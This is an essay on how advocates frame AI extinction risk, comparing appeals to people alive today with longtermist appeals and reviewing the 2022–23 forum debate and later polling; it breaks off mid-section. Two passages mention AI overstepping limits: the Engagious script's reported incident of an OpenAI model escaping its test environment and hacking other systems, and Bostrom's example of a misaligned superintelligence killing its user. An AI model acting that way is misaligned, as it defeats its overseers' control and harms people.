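# Persuading people about AI risk: appeals to people alive today and appeals to humanity's long-term future

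## What are the competing framings of AI risk, and what counts as persuading someone?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes worldwide harm, up to human extinction. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how programmers might give a machine far cleverer than any person a badly chosen goal. Told to solve a mathematical problem, for example, it might turn the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. People could also use AI to cause mass death or seize power. Researchers, charities and some heads of AI companies have tried to get the public and governments to take these dangers seriously. In May 2023, hundreds of them signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear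 war.

The signatories did not say why extinction would be bad. One reason is that everyone alive today would die, along with their children. Another is that future generations would never exist. An advocate can also leave out extinction and talk about lost jobs. Each of these is a framing, a way of presenting a danger that puts one reason for concern ahead of the others.

### Four framings

Present-generation framing is the appeal that AI could kill people alive today. The blogger Scott Alexander gave the standard example in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022): if you are under about fifty, "unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know". Unaligned AI is AI whose goals differ from what people want. Alexander was writing for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

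The descendants framing appeals to the safety of one's children, grandchildren and the next few generations. An example is "Your grandchildren may never grow old, because of what AI companies do this decade."

Long-term-potential framing appeals to the value of humanity's whole future, over centuries or longer, which a catastrophe would destroy. An example is "Human history could run for another million years, and AI could end it in this century." William MacAskill, a philosopher and the best-known advocate of this concern, used a gentler version in a newspaper essay. He asked readers to imagine living every future life themselves, and to consider how careful they would then want people today to be with new technologies. His colleague Toby Ord joked at a policy seminar at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, that humanity spends less on securing its long-term potential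 than on ice cream, according to NTI's *Risky Business*.

Proximate-harm framing appeals to harms people already see or expect soon. An example is "AI is coming for your job, and it is already hurting children." The message-testing firm Engagious lists jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy as proximate harms in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Its script shows how campaigners mix framings. It opens with these problems, moves to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then raises catastrophe.

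### When it happens, and whose loss counts

People who argue about these framings often confuse when a catastrophe would happen with whose loss the speaker asks the listener to care about. Even if extinction were only ten years away, an advocate could describe it as eight billion deaths or as the loss of humanity's entire future.

| Whose loss the speaker counts | Catastrophe within about ten years | Catastrophe a century or more away |
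|---|---|---|
| People alive today | Present-generation: "You and everyone you know could die." | Almost nothing to appeal to, since hardly anyone alive today would still be here |
| Children, grandchildren and the next few generations | Descendants: "Your children may not live to grow up." | Descendants: "Your great-grandchildren could lose control of their world." |
| Every generation that could ever follow | Long-term-potential: "The whole human story could end in our lifetimes." | Long-term-potential: "The values we build into AI now could ruin the next thousand years." |

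Proximate-harm framing has no cell of its own because it concerns harms short of catastrophe. It matches the top left cell on timing and on whose loss counts, and differs only in the size of the harm.

The usual labels add to the confusion. Commentators often divide people who worry about AI into a "near-term" camp, concerned with bias and discrimination, and a "long-term" camp, concerned with systems that escape human control. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary* that both labels are inaccurate, because bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future and failures of control may do significant harm within a decade.

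People who agree on when a catastrophe would happen can still make different decisions if they disagree about whose loss counts. In Alexander's example, you can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. He assumes poverty is a tenth as bad as death. Lifting the billion out of poverty is then worth 1 billion × 0.1, or 100 million deaths averted, and removing the risk of war is worth 10 billion × 0.01, which is also 100 million. Someone who counts only people alive today should be indifferent, but someone who also counts the generations that the war would prevent should choose to remove the risk of war. Alexander says he rigged the numbers to get this disagreement and thinks real choices seldom produce it.

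Telling people that AI will arrive sooner may do little by itself to persuade them. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) summarises a survey experiment that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no date. The dates barely changed support for retraining schemes or a universal basic income. In the university's account, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, yet only the 2060 group worried significantly more, perhaps because that date seemed more believable. These two findings are hard to reconcile. The experiment was about unemployment, so it is weak evidence about how people respond to warnings of extinction.

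### Existential risk and longtermism

Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk in his 2002 paper, defining it as a risk whose bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He placed risks on a grid by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A recession in one country is local and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) extended the scope axis beyond global to risks that affect many generations and to "pan-generational" risks, which affect all or almost all future generations. In this version, an existential risk is crushing in severity and pan-generational in scope, so the definition includes the effect on future generations.

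Only one of Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe, human extinction, requires everybody to die. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches full technological maturity. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a dismal form that nobody can repair. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity in good shape but later loses its prospects permanently. A stable world regime that permanently blocked new technology could qualify even if all its subjects lived long lives. A war that killed most of humanity would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt civilisation and went on as before. It would be a global catastrophe, which is a worldwide harm from which humanity may or may not recover.

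Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain the priority. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit supposed that most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because the surviving 1% could have rebuilt and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps a billion years.

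Bostrom then estimates that if the Earth supports a billion people at a time for a billion years, at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length lie ahead. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million. The same calculation for only the roughly eight billion people alive today gives 80 lives. The difference comes from Bostrom's explicit assumption that a life has the same value whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Anyone who thinks that people who are never born lose nothing will reject the larger figure, but may still find eight billion deaths a sufficient reason to act.

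Ord's definition is shorter. In *The Precipice* (2020) an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk is one that threatens such destruction. A forum post, *Are existential risks just about humanity*, proposes widening this to the potential of humanity "or its 'descendants'", meaning whatever beings humans might evolve into or create. (That use of "descendants" has nothing to do with grandchildren, or with descendants framing.)

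Ordinary listeners hear "existential risk" as "extinction risk", meaning that we could all die. In a technical report on definitions, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2015) describes "existential risk" as jargon and recommends "extinction risk" on some occasions because everyone will understand it. Alexander also uses the popular meaning. His title sets "existential risk" against "long-termism", but on Bostrom's or Ord's definition both terms refer to the long-term future. He contrasts counting the deaths of people alive today with counting the lives that would have come later.

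Longtermism, unlike existential risk, is a moral view, and it implies nothing about whether AI is dangerous. MacAskill, who proposed the word in 2017, now distinguishes two versions, which he set out in a reply beneath Alexander's post. Longtermism holds that people should treat the interests of future generations as "a key moral priority of our time", while strong longtermism holds that those interests should be *the* key moral priority. MacAskill prefers to promote the weaker claim because he is more confident of it and thinks the strong version would recommend the same actions most of the time.

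Plenty of people could hold one of these concerns without the other. A parent who has never thought about the year 3000 can be terrified of AI, and a committed longtermist can judge the danger small and work on something else. The wording also matters, because "future generations" includes grandchildren, while "the long-term future", the phrase in MacAskill's newspaper essay, sounds much more remote. Someone who agrees that future generations matter may be thinking of a young grandchild. When MacAskill argued in his reply that the public responds well to longtermism, two of the three tested messages he quoted were about children and grandchildren. That is evidence for appeals to descendants, and it applies to appeals about the next million years only if listeners treat the two alike.

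### Six meanings of "persuasive"

An advocate who calls a framing persuasive may have any of these results in mind:

- People like the message, or pick it out of a set as the most compelling.
- They believe the risk is real, or think it more probable than they did before.
- They support a policy, such as a duty on AI companies to report dangerous incidents.
- They rank the issue high against others, such as the cost of living. Researchers call this salience.
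- They act: they sign something, give money, or contact a politician.
- They take up a career in reducing the risk.

A framing can succeed on one measure of persuasion and fail on another. Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal Americans reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first round's script, which cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, failed to make catastrophe plausible to conservatives, though liberals found it fairly convincing. The participants nonetheless backed all six proposed safety policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to estimate national percentages, but these show that people can support a policy without believing in the danger that motivated it.

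How likely people think a risk is and how much priority they give it are also separate measurements. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development ends in extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority had little room to rise, and went from 93% to 96%. The audience had chosen to attend, and Soares was both the speaker and a coauthor of the study. It is also easy to agree that something should be "a priority." The survey did not ask anyone to rank AI against issues such as housing or health care, so it did not measure salience.

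Of the things that could count as persuasion, approving of a policy and acting on it are the furthest apart. In the message test behind *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), with 1,063 respondents, risks to jobs and to children showed the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 to read one of several invented politicians' statements about AI and automation, or none. A pessimistic statement, which warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions, raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. About 43% of the sample said they would sign, but only about 3% went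 to the website and did so. The experiment did not include a statement about extinction, so it cannot show which framing is more persuasive.

Stirring up feeling does not guarantee action either. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents read climate messages written as if they were letters from the future. The letters increased the parents' empathy with people living in 2050 but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their giving to climate charities.

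Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured effects on both attitudes and real petition signatures. They had chatbots argue for one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, in conversations with British adults. Participants who signed had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The effect on attitudes had essentially no correlation with the effect on signing across the fifteen versions of the conversation in the first study (r = 0.05), and the correlation was weak and far from significant across eight strategies in the second (r = 0.18). With so few points, the studies could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Instructing the chatbot to pack its case with information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst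 of the eight strategies at getting signatures. It increased signing by 16.2 percentage points, against 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already had. The study did not test whether AI risk works the same way, but if it does, the framing that persuades a sceptic may be a poor choice for getting a worried person to write to their representative.

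Polls can miss a message's effect on careers, because that effect depends on very few people. A message that 95 listeners in 100 dislike will score badly even if it leads the other five to change jobs. MacAskill made a related point in his reply to Alexander. He wrote that even within very similar audiences, some people love a message that others hate, and that people who have known an idea for years are bad at guessing who will react which way. He recommended promoting both "existential risk" and "longtermism" and seeing how each caught on.

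## Why did advocates debate dropping the longtermist pitch in 2022 and 2023?

Until about 2022, much of the recruiting for work on catastrophic AI risk went through effective altruism, and it often began with ethics. A student would join an introductory reading group, spend some weeks on why certain charities do far more good than others, and reach AI after a week on longtermism. Many recruiters had come in this way themselves. By 2022 a number of them expected AI to become dangerous within a few decades, and they began to ask why newcomers should have to decide how much people in the far future matter before hearing about the danger.

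### Shulman's common-sense case

Carl Shulman, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already made a case for reducing existential risk that didn't depend on longtermist philosophy. In *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*, a podcast interview released by the careers charity 80,000 Hours in October 2021, he applied an ordinary government cost-benefit test to human extinction.

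American agencies will spend up to about $4 million to save one citizen's life. At that rate, the deaths of all 330 million or so Americans would be a loss of about $1,300 trillion. The interview uses Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century. Reducing that chance by a hundredth of its size is then worth 1,300 trillion × 1/6 × 1/100, or about $2.2 trillion, counting only American lives. Shulman thought that intelligent spending could achieve this reduction for less than a thousandth of that amount. He pointed out that NASA had used the same kind of argument to get money for tracking asteroids.

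The calculation is a little too generous because it treats Ord's one in six as the chance of extinction, though his figure covers every kind of existential catastrophe, including some that leave people alive. But the conclusion would still hold with a lower figure, and it doesn't depend on counting future generations. A sceptic can dispute only how likely the disaster is and how cheaply anyone can make it less likely.

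Academic versions of the argument followed. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that democratic governments cannot base their catastrophe policy on longtermism, because longtermism would justify extreme costs to the present generation. The economics paper *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* starts from the $10 million or more per life that American agencies now use.

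### Nanda and Alexander

In February 2022, Neel Nanda made the argument to the people who ran the reading groups in his post *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (EA is effective altruism and x-risk is existential risk). Nanda studies the inner workings of AI systems and had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, but he wrote the post in a personal capacity.

Nanda did not really consider himself a longtermist. He doubted total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing across everyone who ever lives. He cared somewhat more about people alive today than about the next generations, and much more about them than about distant generations. He wrote that none of this made an important difference to his choice of work, because two claims were enough to justify it: AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and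 biological threats such as engineered pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was 10 to 20%.

He admitted that these claims are strange and that a newcomer is right to doubt them. He cut everything else for that reason, since each further claim is another point at which the listener may give up. In the comments he said that a recruiter can convince people of only so many weird ideas. If only one gets across, he wanted it to be the probability of catastrophe, because people who accept that will mostly agree about what to do, whereas people who accept only the moral claim will not.

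His replacement pitch began with people who had changed history, such as Norman Borlaug, whose high-yield wheat may have saved 250 million lives. He then asked which young technologies could matter as much, and picked out AI and synthetic biology. Finally, he compared humans living alongside a more intelligent machine to gorillas, which survive largely because humans want them to.

Nanda saw a danger in his own advice, since the movement might never have taken up AI if early effective altruists had reduced their message to fighting global poverty. He accepted that risk, but only for introductory material.

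Alexander published his post two months later. He had read Nanda's, and he apologised for accidental plagiarism when a commenter pointed out how similar the two were. He cited a report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Those dates would put the danger within most readers' lifetimes, yet effective altruists were introducing the subject by asking people to give equal weight to descendants in the year 30,000.

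Alexander's main contribution was to compare the objections that each pitch draws. Someone who hears about the year 30,000 will reply that nobody can know how today's actions affect it, and the conversation turns to that objection, whereas a warning that they may die soon will make them ask whether that is really likely, which is the question the speaker needs to answer. Alexander also thought that starting with present deaths would head off the accusation that advocates neglect people who are suffering now. He still wanted philosophers whose real motive is longtermism to say so, and he wrote that a few projects, such as raising economic growth by 0.01% a year for centuries, make sense only to longtermists.

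### How likely does the catastrophe have to be?

Several people who took AI risk seriously doubted that the shorter pitch was easier to make. A commenter under Alexander's post pointed out that a longtermist can justify the work even if the chance of catastrophe in the next thirty years is only one in a thousand, because so much of the future depends on it. Someone who discounts the future by 5% a year cannot easily do the same. The commenter argued that "you and everyone you know will die" is urgent only if the probability is around one percent or more, and called the arguments for such figures brittle. Their own estimate came from years of work on the problem, and they had little evidence to offer a stranger beyond their word.

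Another commenter described how hard it is to make the case for AI risk at a party without longtermism. The listener has to believe that transformative AI will arrive within ten to thirty years and that it may well kill everyone, and it is hard to defend either claim without sounding "a little nuts". The commenter added that many people treat a 1% chance as zero, and thought longtermism let the speaker avoid arguing about dates altogether.

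Someone who taught the introductory groups answered by converting the probability into expected deaths per year. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a century, the yearly chance is about one in a thousand. Among 7 billion people, that is 7 million expected deaths a year, about 17 times the toll of malaria. A 1% chance gives 700,000 a year, which would still make AI risk as important as malaria. A 0.1% chance gives 70,000, and the teacher conceded that other problems would then deserve more resources. So the case based on people alive today can work at probabilities lower than Nanda's 10 to 20%, but it gets weak somewhere below 1%.

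Whether the case for AI safety needs to count future generations also depends on what safety costs. A reader of Nanda's post supposed that $100 billion would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. Counting seven generations of eight billion people, that comes to about $1,780 per life, against roughly $4,500 for a leading malaria charity. Counting only people alive today, it comes to $12,500, well above the charity's figure. Another reader thought the same cut would take less than $10 billion, which brings the cost per present life below $1,250 and makes safety the better value even without future generations. Nobody has measured this cost, so estimates can easily differ tenfold.

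Eli Lifland, a forecaster, discussed this in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022). He agreed that longtermism had a branding problem and that recruiters should probably not begin with the equal worth of future people, but he did not think they could leave future people out of the reasoning. Alexander answered that an ordinary person choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages does not need a calculation. He also acknowledged that his own longtermism came down to a sense that extinction would be worse than even many billions of deaths. Lifland replied that the original post had not mentioned this, and that honesty required telling anyone who might take up the work.

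Some practical choices also depend on longtermism. Commenters gave the example of shelters from which a few survivors could rebuild. A longtermist may think such shelters very valuable, for the reason Parfit gave about the surviving 1%. Someone who counts only deaths among people alive today would rather prevent a pandemic. Commenters saw less of a difference for AI, since a hostile superintelligence would probably leave no survivors.

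### What newcomers found hard to accept

The two sides reported opposite experiences with beginners. Nanda said that many members of his reading groups found longtermism weird. A reader who had just finished an eight-week introductory course agreed, writing that the weeks on longtermism and existential risk had made them doubt whether they belonged in effective altruism. Another organiser recalled that group members accepted longtermism quite easily but struggled with the claims about AI. The organiser noted that the moral case for longtermism fits in a couple of sentences, while Nanda's shortest case for AI risk ran to more than a page.

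All of this is recollection from people who taught small groups of students who had signed up to discuss ethics, so it is almost no evidence about the general public. Nanda and the organiser still came close to agreeing. Nanda said he would be happy for courses to keep some longtermism if they taught it after existential risk and made clear that nobody had to accept it to work on AI.

In a comment on Alexander's post, a psychology professor agreed that existential risk gets more attention from outsiders, partly because films have made it familiar. But he argued that people who already believe in the danger may burn out or become fatalistic, and that a picture of a good future gives them something to work for. He suspected that many members of the public would also respond better to hope than to alarm, though he called this a hunch that somebody ought to test. He warned against describing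 futures full of machines and space colonies, which many religious and conservative people would not think worth saving.

### *What We Owe the Future*

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* came out in August 2022, and its publicity gave longtermism far more attention than the forum posts had. Karpf's *Against Jackpot-Longtermism* listed a *New York Times* excerpt, a *Time* cover story, a *Foreign Affairs* article, a *New Yorker* profile and an interview with the podcaster Ezra Klein. Karpf found the philosophy tolerable as a thought experiment but troubling as a social movement popular with rich technologists such as Elon Musk. Journalists were now introducing concern about AI to the public under the name "longtermism", which Nanda and Alexander wanted to leave out.

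MacAskill himself also appealed to the interests of people alive today. In his newspaper essay, which a blog reposted as *The Case for Longtermism* (2022), he stressed how much those interests overlap with the interests of later generations, and gave controlling AI as an example.

At about the same time he answered Alexander, arguing that audiences differ and that the weak version of longtermism might be the better introduction. Polling by the research group Rethink Priorities, as he read it, had found similar reactions to both ideas and poor ones to AI risk. Early reviews of the book were mostly favourable, and the hostile ones objected more to billionaires or utilitarianism than to concern for future people. But many people hated the idea of AI risk and saw it as doomsday cultism or an obsession of the technology industry. Since most specialists think AI makes up the larger part of existential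 risk, a campaign about existential risk would soon become a campaign about AI and meet the same dislike. He also feared that people who joined only out of fear for their own lives would change sides if the facts changed.

A reply in the thread reversed this reasoning. Its writer argued that anyone who works on AI risk must eventually accept the arguments about AI, and that starting with longtermism adds a step without making those arguments easier to accept. The writer knew of very few people who believed that AI might kill everyone but declined to act because they did not care about future generations. They admitted that advocates had put much more work into refining the longtermist message, so a poor result for the AI risk message might only mean that nobody had yet found good words for it. They limited the argument to recruiting people for careers, and allowed that MacAskill might be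 right about changing a whole society's values.

The book also prompted a correction from Matthew Yglesias, a widely read American political commentator. In *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* (2022), published in his newsletter Slow Boring, he wrote that he had been wrong to present the message of people worried about AI as a philosophical claim about time. They were claiming that current research could well lead to human extinction within 20 to 40 years. In his view, that factual claim is controversial, but nobody needs an unusual philosophy to agree that people should try to prevent extinction. He imagined someone who, while checking on a mosquito-net charity, discovers a new malaria parasite that will probably wipe out humanity. He argued that this person should spend their time proving that the parasite exists, and can leave out the worldview that led them to study mosquito nets.

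He also answered Lifland, questioning whether most people ever have to rank causes. He was already doing nearly everything a columnist could do about AI, which was to write about it occasionally, and he still gave a tenth of his subscription income to global health. His answer works for a columnist or a donor, but it doesn't help a graduate choosing one career or a foundation with a fixed budget, the people recruiters most wanted to reach.

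A reader commented that Alexander might as well warn of the coming of Zorp the Surveyor, the lizard god of a doomsday cult in the television comedy *Parks and Recreation*. Leaving out the philosophy had not made this reader easier to convince. The objection had moved to the probability of the danger, as Alexander had predicted.

Another proposal, *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* (September 2022), called for people with many different values to agree on fighting existential risk without relying on guesses about how large the future will be.

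### FTX, ChatGPT and Zabel's memo

Two events in November 2022 affected the debate more than any of the posts. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. His charitable fund had promised to support projects "to improve humanity's long-term prospects", so the collapse damaged longtermism's reputation as well as its funding. At the end of the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and within weeks millions of people had used an AI system that could hold a conversation.

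A memo by Claire Zabel shows how opinion shifted over that period. Zabel led the team at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, that funded the growth of the longtermist community. She wrote the memo in July 2022, before these events, for people going to a retreat. She posted it in June 2023, after the events, with notes on what had changed.

She proposed "x-risk first" recruiting. Recruiters would tell people that existential risks are plausible and near, that "you and your loved ones might literally die" because a few people are being reckless with technology, and that stopping them is good and noble. She thought this message matched ordinary morality, and noted that many popular stories are about saving the world. The word "longtermism" makes people think of sustainability and distant problems, which is misleading if the technology is about to arrive.

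To get past habit, she asked her colleagues to imagine waking up with no memory of their movement, hearing the arguments about extinction, and choosing the best way to bring in others. She thought inventing effective altruism and longtermism to do this would strike them as overcomplicated. The old approach had made sense ten years earlier, when the danger seemed remote and people needed a special reason to care.

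She listed what had changed since 2012. AI had improved quickly and visibly, and more credible people were making the case for concern. COVID-19 had made engineered pandemics easier to imagine and shown respected institutions coping badly. Political shocks such as Brexit and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had perhaps made sudden upheaval seem normal. In 2023 she added a note that AI progress now seemed to her a stronger reason than all the others.

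Zabel's best argument against her own position was that she knew of relatively few people working full-time on AI or biological risk who had come in through concern about existential risk alone. A surprisingly large share had come through effective altruism. In 2023 she noted that this had become less true. The evidence was weak from the start, because recruiters had mostly offered the effective altruist route, so the number of people who took it doesn't show how many would have taken another. She also suspected that her colleagues overrated the approach that had worked on them.

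In 2022, effective altruism also benefited from its work against poverty, which made it likeable and so made existential risk seem less odd. By 2023 she thought this advantage had shrunk greatly and might have disappeared. She did not say why. FTX is the obvious explanation, though AI's new prominence would also have reduced the advantage. She asked only for a moderate shift of effort for a few years, and wanted the older kind of recruiting to continue.

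One commenter agreed with most of this but worried that effective altruists might have taken much longer to notice AI if they had settled on a fixed message in the early 2010s. Nanda had raised the same worry about his own proposal.

### How the debate ended

Advocates never formally settled the argument, but their public appeals came to focus on people alive today. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligent AI, wrote in *Time* that "literally everyone on Earth will die". The one-sentence statement of May 2023 warned of extinction and did not mention future generations.

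Critics kept talking about longtermism. The philosopher Alice Crary's *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (April 2023) attacked it as an outgrowth of effective altruism. A Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson, quoted in Ball's *From Bloomberg's Parmy Olson* (2023), conceded that fear of extinction had entered the mainstream but attributed this partly to Silicon Valley's fixation on longtermism. Olson called the chance of extinction tiny. Alexander had hoped that dropping the philosophy would prevent such attacks, but it did not, probably because reporters already knew what many of the advocates believed.

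In August 2024, some people were still unaware of the earlier discussion. In *Humanity isn’t remotely longtermist* (2024), Seth Herd argued that most people barely care about events even twenty years away. When a commenter linked Alexander's post, Herd said he had not seen it and that the point had only become more urgent.

Herd also advised discussing timelines first. In his experience, people who say that AGI would not kill anyone often mean that it will not arrive in their lifetime, and they have no interest in the rest of the argument until they change their minds about that. He recommended saying calmly that many experts expect AGI soon and many do not, so it might well be soon. This advice is in tension with Menon and Zhang's experiment on job losses, in which earlier dates hardly changed support for policies, though Herd was relying only on conversations.

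In 2025 effective altruists took up the subject again, as a question about their own priorities. In March their online forum held a debate week on whether it is better to reduce the chance of extinction or to improve the futures in which humanity survives, and MacAskill took part. That month, readers were also discussing 80,000 Hours' decision to focus on AGI.

Campaigns to pause AI development also reopened the argument in the comments on Nanda's old post. One commenter supposed that AI has a 2% chance of causing catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve it. If advanced AI would otherwise cure the diseases that kill people, the pause would mean ten more years of deaths at about 68 million a year, or 680 million people. That is 8.3% of everyone alive, in exchange for a reduction of one percentage point in the chance that everyone dies. On these assumptions, a ten-year pause benefits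 people alive today only if it lowers the risk by more than 8.3 percentage points. Halving Nanda's estimate of 10 to 20% would lower it by 5 to 10 points, so the pause would be close to break-even even on his higher estimate.

Nanda accepted that his argument could not justify a long pause for a small reduction in risk. He replied that few people reason like this, since most would also mind losing their grandchildren and everything they hoped to leave behind, and many regard death in old age as natural. He still thought his two claims were enough to justify more safety research and better monitoring of AI systems, which would burden people alive today far less than a pause.

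## How does the public react to longtermism when it is tested?

The people who argued over longtermism in 2022 had almost no data on how the public reacted to it. Rethink Priorities, a research group that runs surveys for effective altruist organisations, pointed this out in November 2024, when it published three surveys meant to provide some. Until then, the best evidence came from the group's earlier message tests, which MacAskill quoted in his reply to Alexander.

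### The tests MacAskill quoted

To back his view that the public liked longtermism about as well as existential risk, MacAskill listed the three messages that had scored best:

- The Covid pandemic shows that unforeseen events can be devastating, so people must prepare for pandemics and for other threats to "humanity's long-term future".
- Any single threat may be unlikely in a given year, but the odds that "your children or grandchildren" will face one are uncomfortably high.
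- It matters that the future goes well for our grandchildren and also for "the children of their children".

Even the message about the children's children doesn't extend very far into the future. If a generation lasts thirty years, someone with a newborn baby will have great-great-grandchildren in about ninety years. The pandemic message does mention the long-term future, but it starts from a disaster that respondents were living through, so nobody can tell which part appealed to them. A reader of MacAskill's reply objected similarly that two of the three messages were mostly about risk and that even the third might owe its score to the idea of ensuring a good future.

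MacAskill also reported that the terms "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did quite a bit better than "existential risk". The researchers had not tested a message about AI, but they had asked how much the government should prepare for each of about ten dangers. AI came last, though MacAskill did not think this meant much.

The same reader could not find the tests on Rethink's website and asked for a link. The original report does not seem to be public. Rethink mentions the tests in *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*, a funding appeal on Manifund, where donors back proposed projects, but refers readers to MacAskill's comment for the details. Rethink also says in the appeal that more than 80% of the team's projects are private commissions and that it cannot share many of them. So outsiders don't know how many people took part, which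 messages lost, or by how much.

David Moss, who manages Rethink's survey team, explained on Manifund why nobody had paid for a public study. He said a charity will pay to test its own advertisement, but whether to use the word "longtermism" matters only a little to each of many organisations, so none of them wants to cover the cost. Small donors on the site gave the first money, and Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Zabel worked, added $88,240.

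### Nine names and their descriptions

One of the three surveys, of about 2,100 American adults, measured reactions to an idea's name separately from reactions to the idea itself. Rethink randomly assigned 690 respondents to rate names alone, 696 to rate descriptions without the names, and 710 to rate names and descriptions together. Everyone used a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal". As in the other two surveys, Rethink weighted the answers to match the adult population.

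The nine names included effective altruism, effective giving, existential risk reduction and longtermism. "Positive action" served as a benchmark because it is vague and pleasant, and few people would object to it. Rethink gave existential risk reduction and global catastrophic risk reduction the same description, a field that tries to reduce the risks from pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technologies that "place civilization at risk". It described longtermism as the view that a key moral priority today is to have a good influence on the long-term future, "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away".

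Longtermism did badly in all three groups. It was the only idea that scored low as a bare name and stayed low when people read a description. Most of the other names scored low on their own and higher with a description, because many respondents had stayed neutral about names they didn't understand. Existential security, for example, was an unpopular name, but its description was much better received. Effective giving, high impact giving and positive action were popular from the start and gained little from a description. Global catastrophic risk reduction did at least moderately well in every group, and as a bare name it finished just behind effective giving and high impact giving.

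Rethink also asked people to pick their favourite and least favourite items. They picked longtermism most often as their least favourite and least often as their favourite. MacAskill argues that some people love a message that others hate. If that were true of longtermism, many people should also have picked it as their favourite, but few did. A survey of this size would hardly detect a handful of enthusiasts, though.

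### Longtermism against AI safety

Another survey asked roughly 1,200 British adults to rate longtermism alongside specific causes, showing them a name and a description for each of seven items. AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction were rated highest. Effective altruism, effective giving and climate change action were slightly lower, and longtermism was far behind. In the discussion under the report, Moss gave average ratings for four of the seven and estimated how many people would rate AI safety above each of the others.

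| Item | Average rating (1 to 7) | Estimated share rating AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

A share of 50% would mean that people like two items equally, so AI safety and global catastrophic risk reduction were practically tied. Rethink Priorities made the same kind of estimate for longtermism and its nearest rival, effective giving. It estimated from the ratings that about 70% of people would choose effective giving if they had to pick one, though nobody actually made this choice.

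The average of 4.75 is above the scale's midpoint of 4, so the British public mildly liked longtermism, but it liked everything else on the list more. Respondents rated the items side by side, and longtermism may have looked stranger next to pandemic preparedness than it would have alone. Moss said the design was not a good way to measure how many people would take an interest in an idea if they met it by itself.

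Rethink also asked which topic people would most like to learn about. Global catastrophic risk reduction came first, AI safety was close behind, and longtermism came last. Pandemic preparedness did poorly on this question, although people liked it. Rethink suspected that after Covid people felt they already knew enough about it.

These results surprised traders on the prediction site Manifold, who had expected effective giving to beat AI safety. The results also seem at odds with the earlier tests, in which AI came last among the dangers a government should prepare for. ChatGPT's release in the meantime may explain some of the change, but the questions were also very different. Someone who thinks a powerful technology should be safe could give "AI safety" a 7 and still find the idea of extinction by AI ridiculous. The British survey therefore doesn't disprove MacAskill's fear that the public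 would hate the idea of AI *risk*.

### AI with and without extinction

The survey that comes closest to answering this question did not include longtermism. About 1,400 American adults read short descriptions of eight causes and said how much they would like a movement that promoted giving resources to each. Each cause had a moderate wording and a more controversial one, and participants saw one of the two at random, so about 700 people rated each wording.

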